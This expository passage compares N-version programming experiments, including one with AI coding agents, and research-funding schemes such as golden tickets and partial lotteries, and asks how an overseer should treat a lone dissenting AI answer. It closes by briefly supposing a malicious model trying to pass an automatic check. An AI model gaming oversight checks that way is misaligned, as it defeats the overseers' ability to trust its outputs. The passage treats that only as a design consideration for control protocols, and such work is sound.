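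Knight and Leveson concluded that voting systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. They also warned that their result came from a single problem and might not apply to others.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. AI agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification, and 48 passed the 200 initial tests. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with 115 expected. Many agents made the same geometric mistake, even though they used different programming languages and models from different companies.

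Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, and a voting group of three failed on 131. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 tests. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. A longer acceptance test of 1,000 random inputs would almost certainly have removed that program too, because it failed on about 1% of inputs. But an overseer with an unsolved problem could not run such a test, because it needs known correct results like those the experiment had.

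Some systems stop when their programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the plane to fly on and land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Stopping made sense in both cases because a safe alternative existed. An overseer should check for a safe alternative before withholding a lone answer, because a theorem can safely go unannounced for a month but withholding a correct storm warning may be unsafe.

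### When one reviewer can overrule a panel

Research funders also worry about losing good ideas that only one person recognises. Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one of its programmes save a proposal that the others would reject, an arrangement often called a golden ticket. Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment 2025* explains that panels deciding by consensus may exclude some breakthrough ideas as too risky or even naive.

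Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process* describes a panel of 21 members who never meet. Three of them rate each proposal independently, and each member can cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives such a vote, but a final screening of the applicants can still disqualify it. According to AIP's FYI, a science policy news service, a White House report in July 2026 recommended these votes, known as golden tickets, for US agencies.

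Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found no study that compared the results of projects funded by single-reviewer votes with those of projects chosen in other ways. He tested the reasoning behind such votes on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, using later citations as the measure of success. Picking papers that had one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score, did about as well as a lottery. Picking the papers with the highest average scores did 7.75 percentile points better.

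Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who rated it highly enough for acceptance. The difference in later citations was close to zero.

These results count against golden tickets but are not conclusive. Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Reviewers also give up nothing by giving a high score, but they may save a single decisive vote for a proposal they understand unusually well. Golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs, and an average could hide a few of those.

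How well the comparison with AI holds depends on why one member disagrees. If reviewers have similar ability and their scores vary by chance, a lone high score is mostly noise, much like one odd answer from many copies of the same model. A much stronger model, however, may have found something the others could not. One member's confidence is weak evidence in either case, but a model's answer, unlike most research proposals, often comes with something an overseer can test, such as a proof or a program.

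Austria's 1000 Ideas programme relies on chance rather than a single supporter. Experts first decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and a partial lottery then chooses among them. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that citations varied more among its projects than among conventionally funded ones, and that about a quarter of the grant holders said they had not achieved their original aims. An overseer with more promising lone answers than reviewers could similarly run a quick automatic check first, then choose at random which of the answers that pass get a full review. A malicious model could try to pass the first check, but it could not influence the draw.
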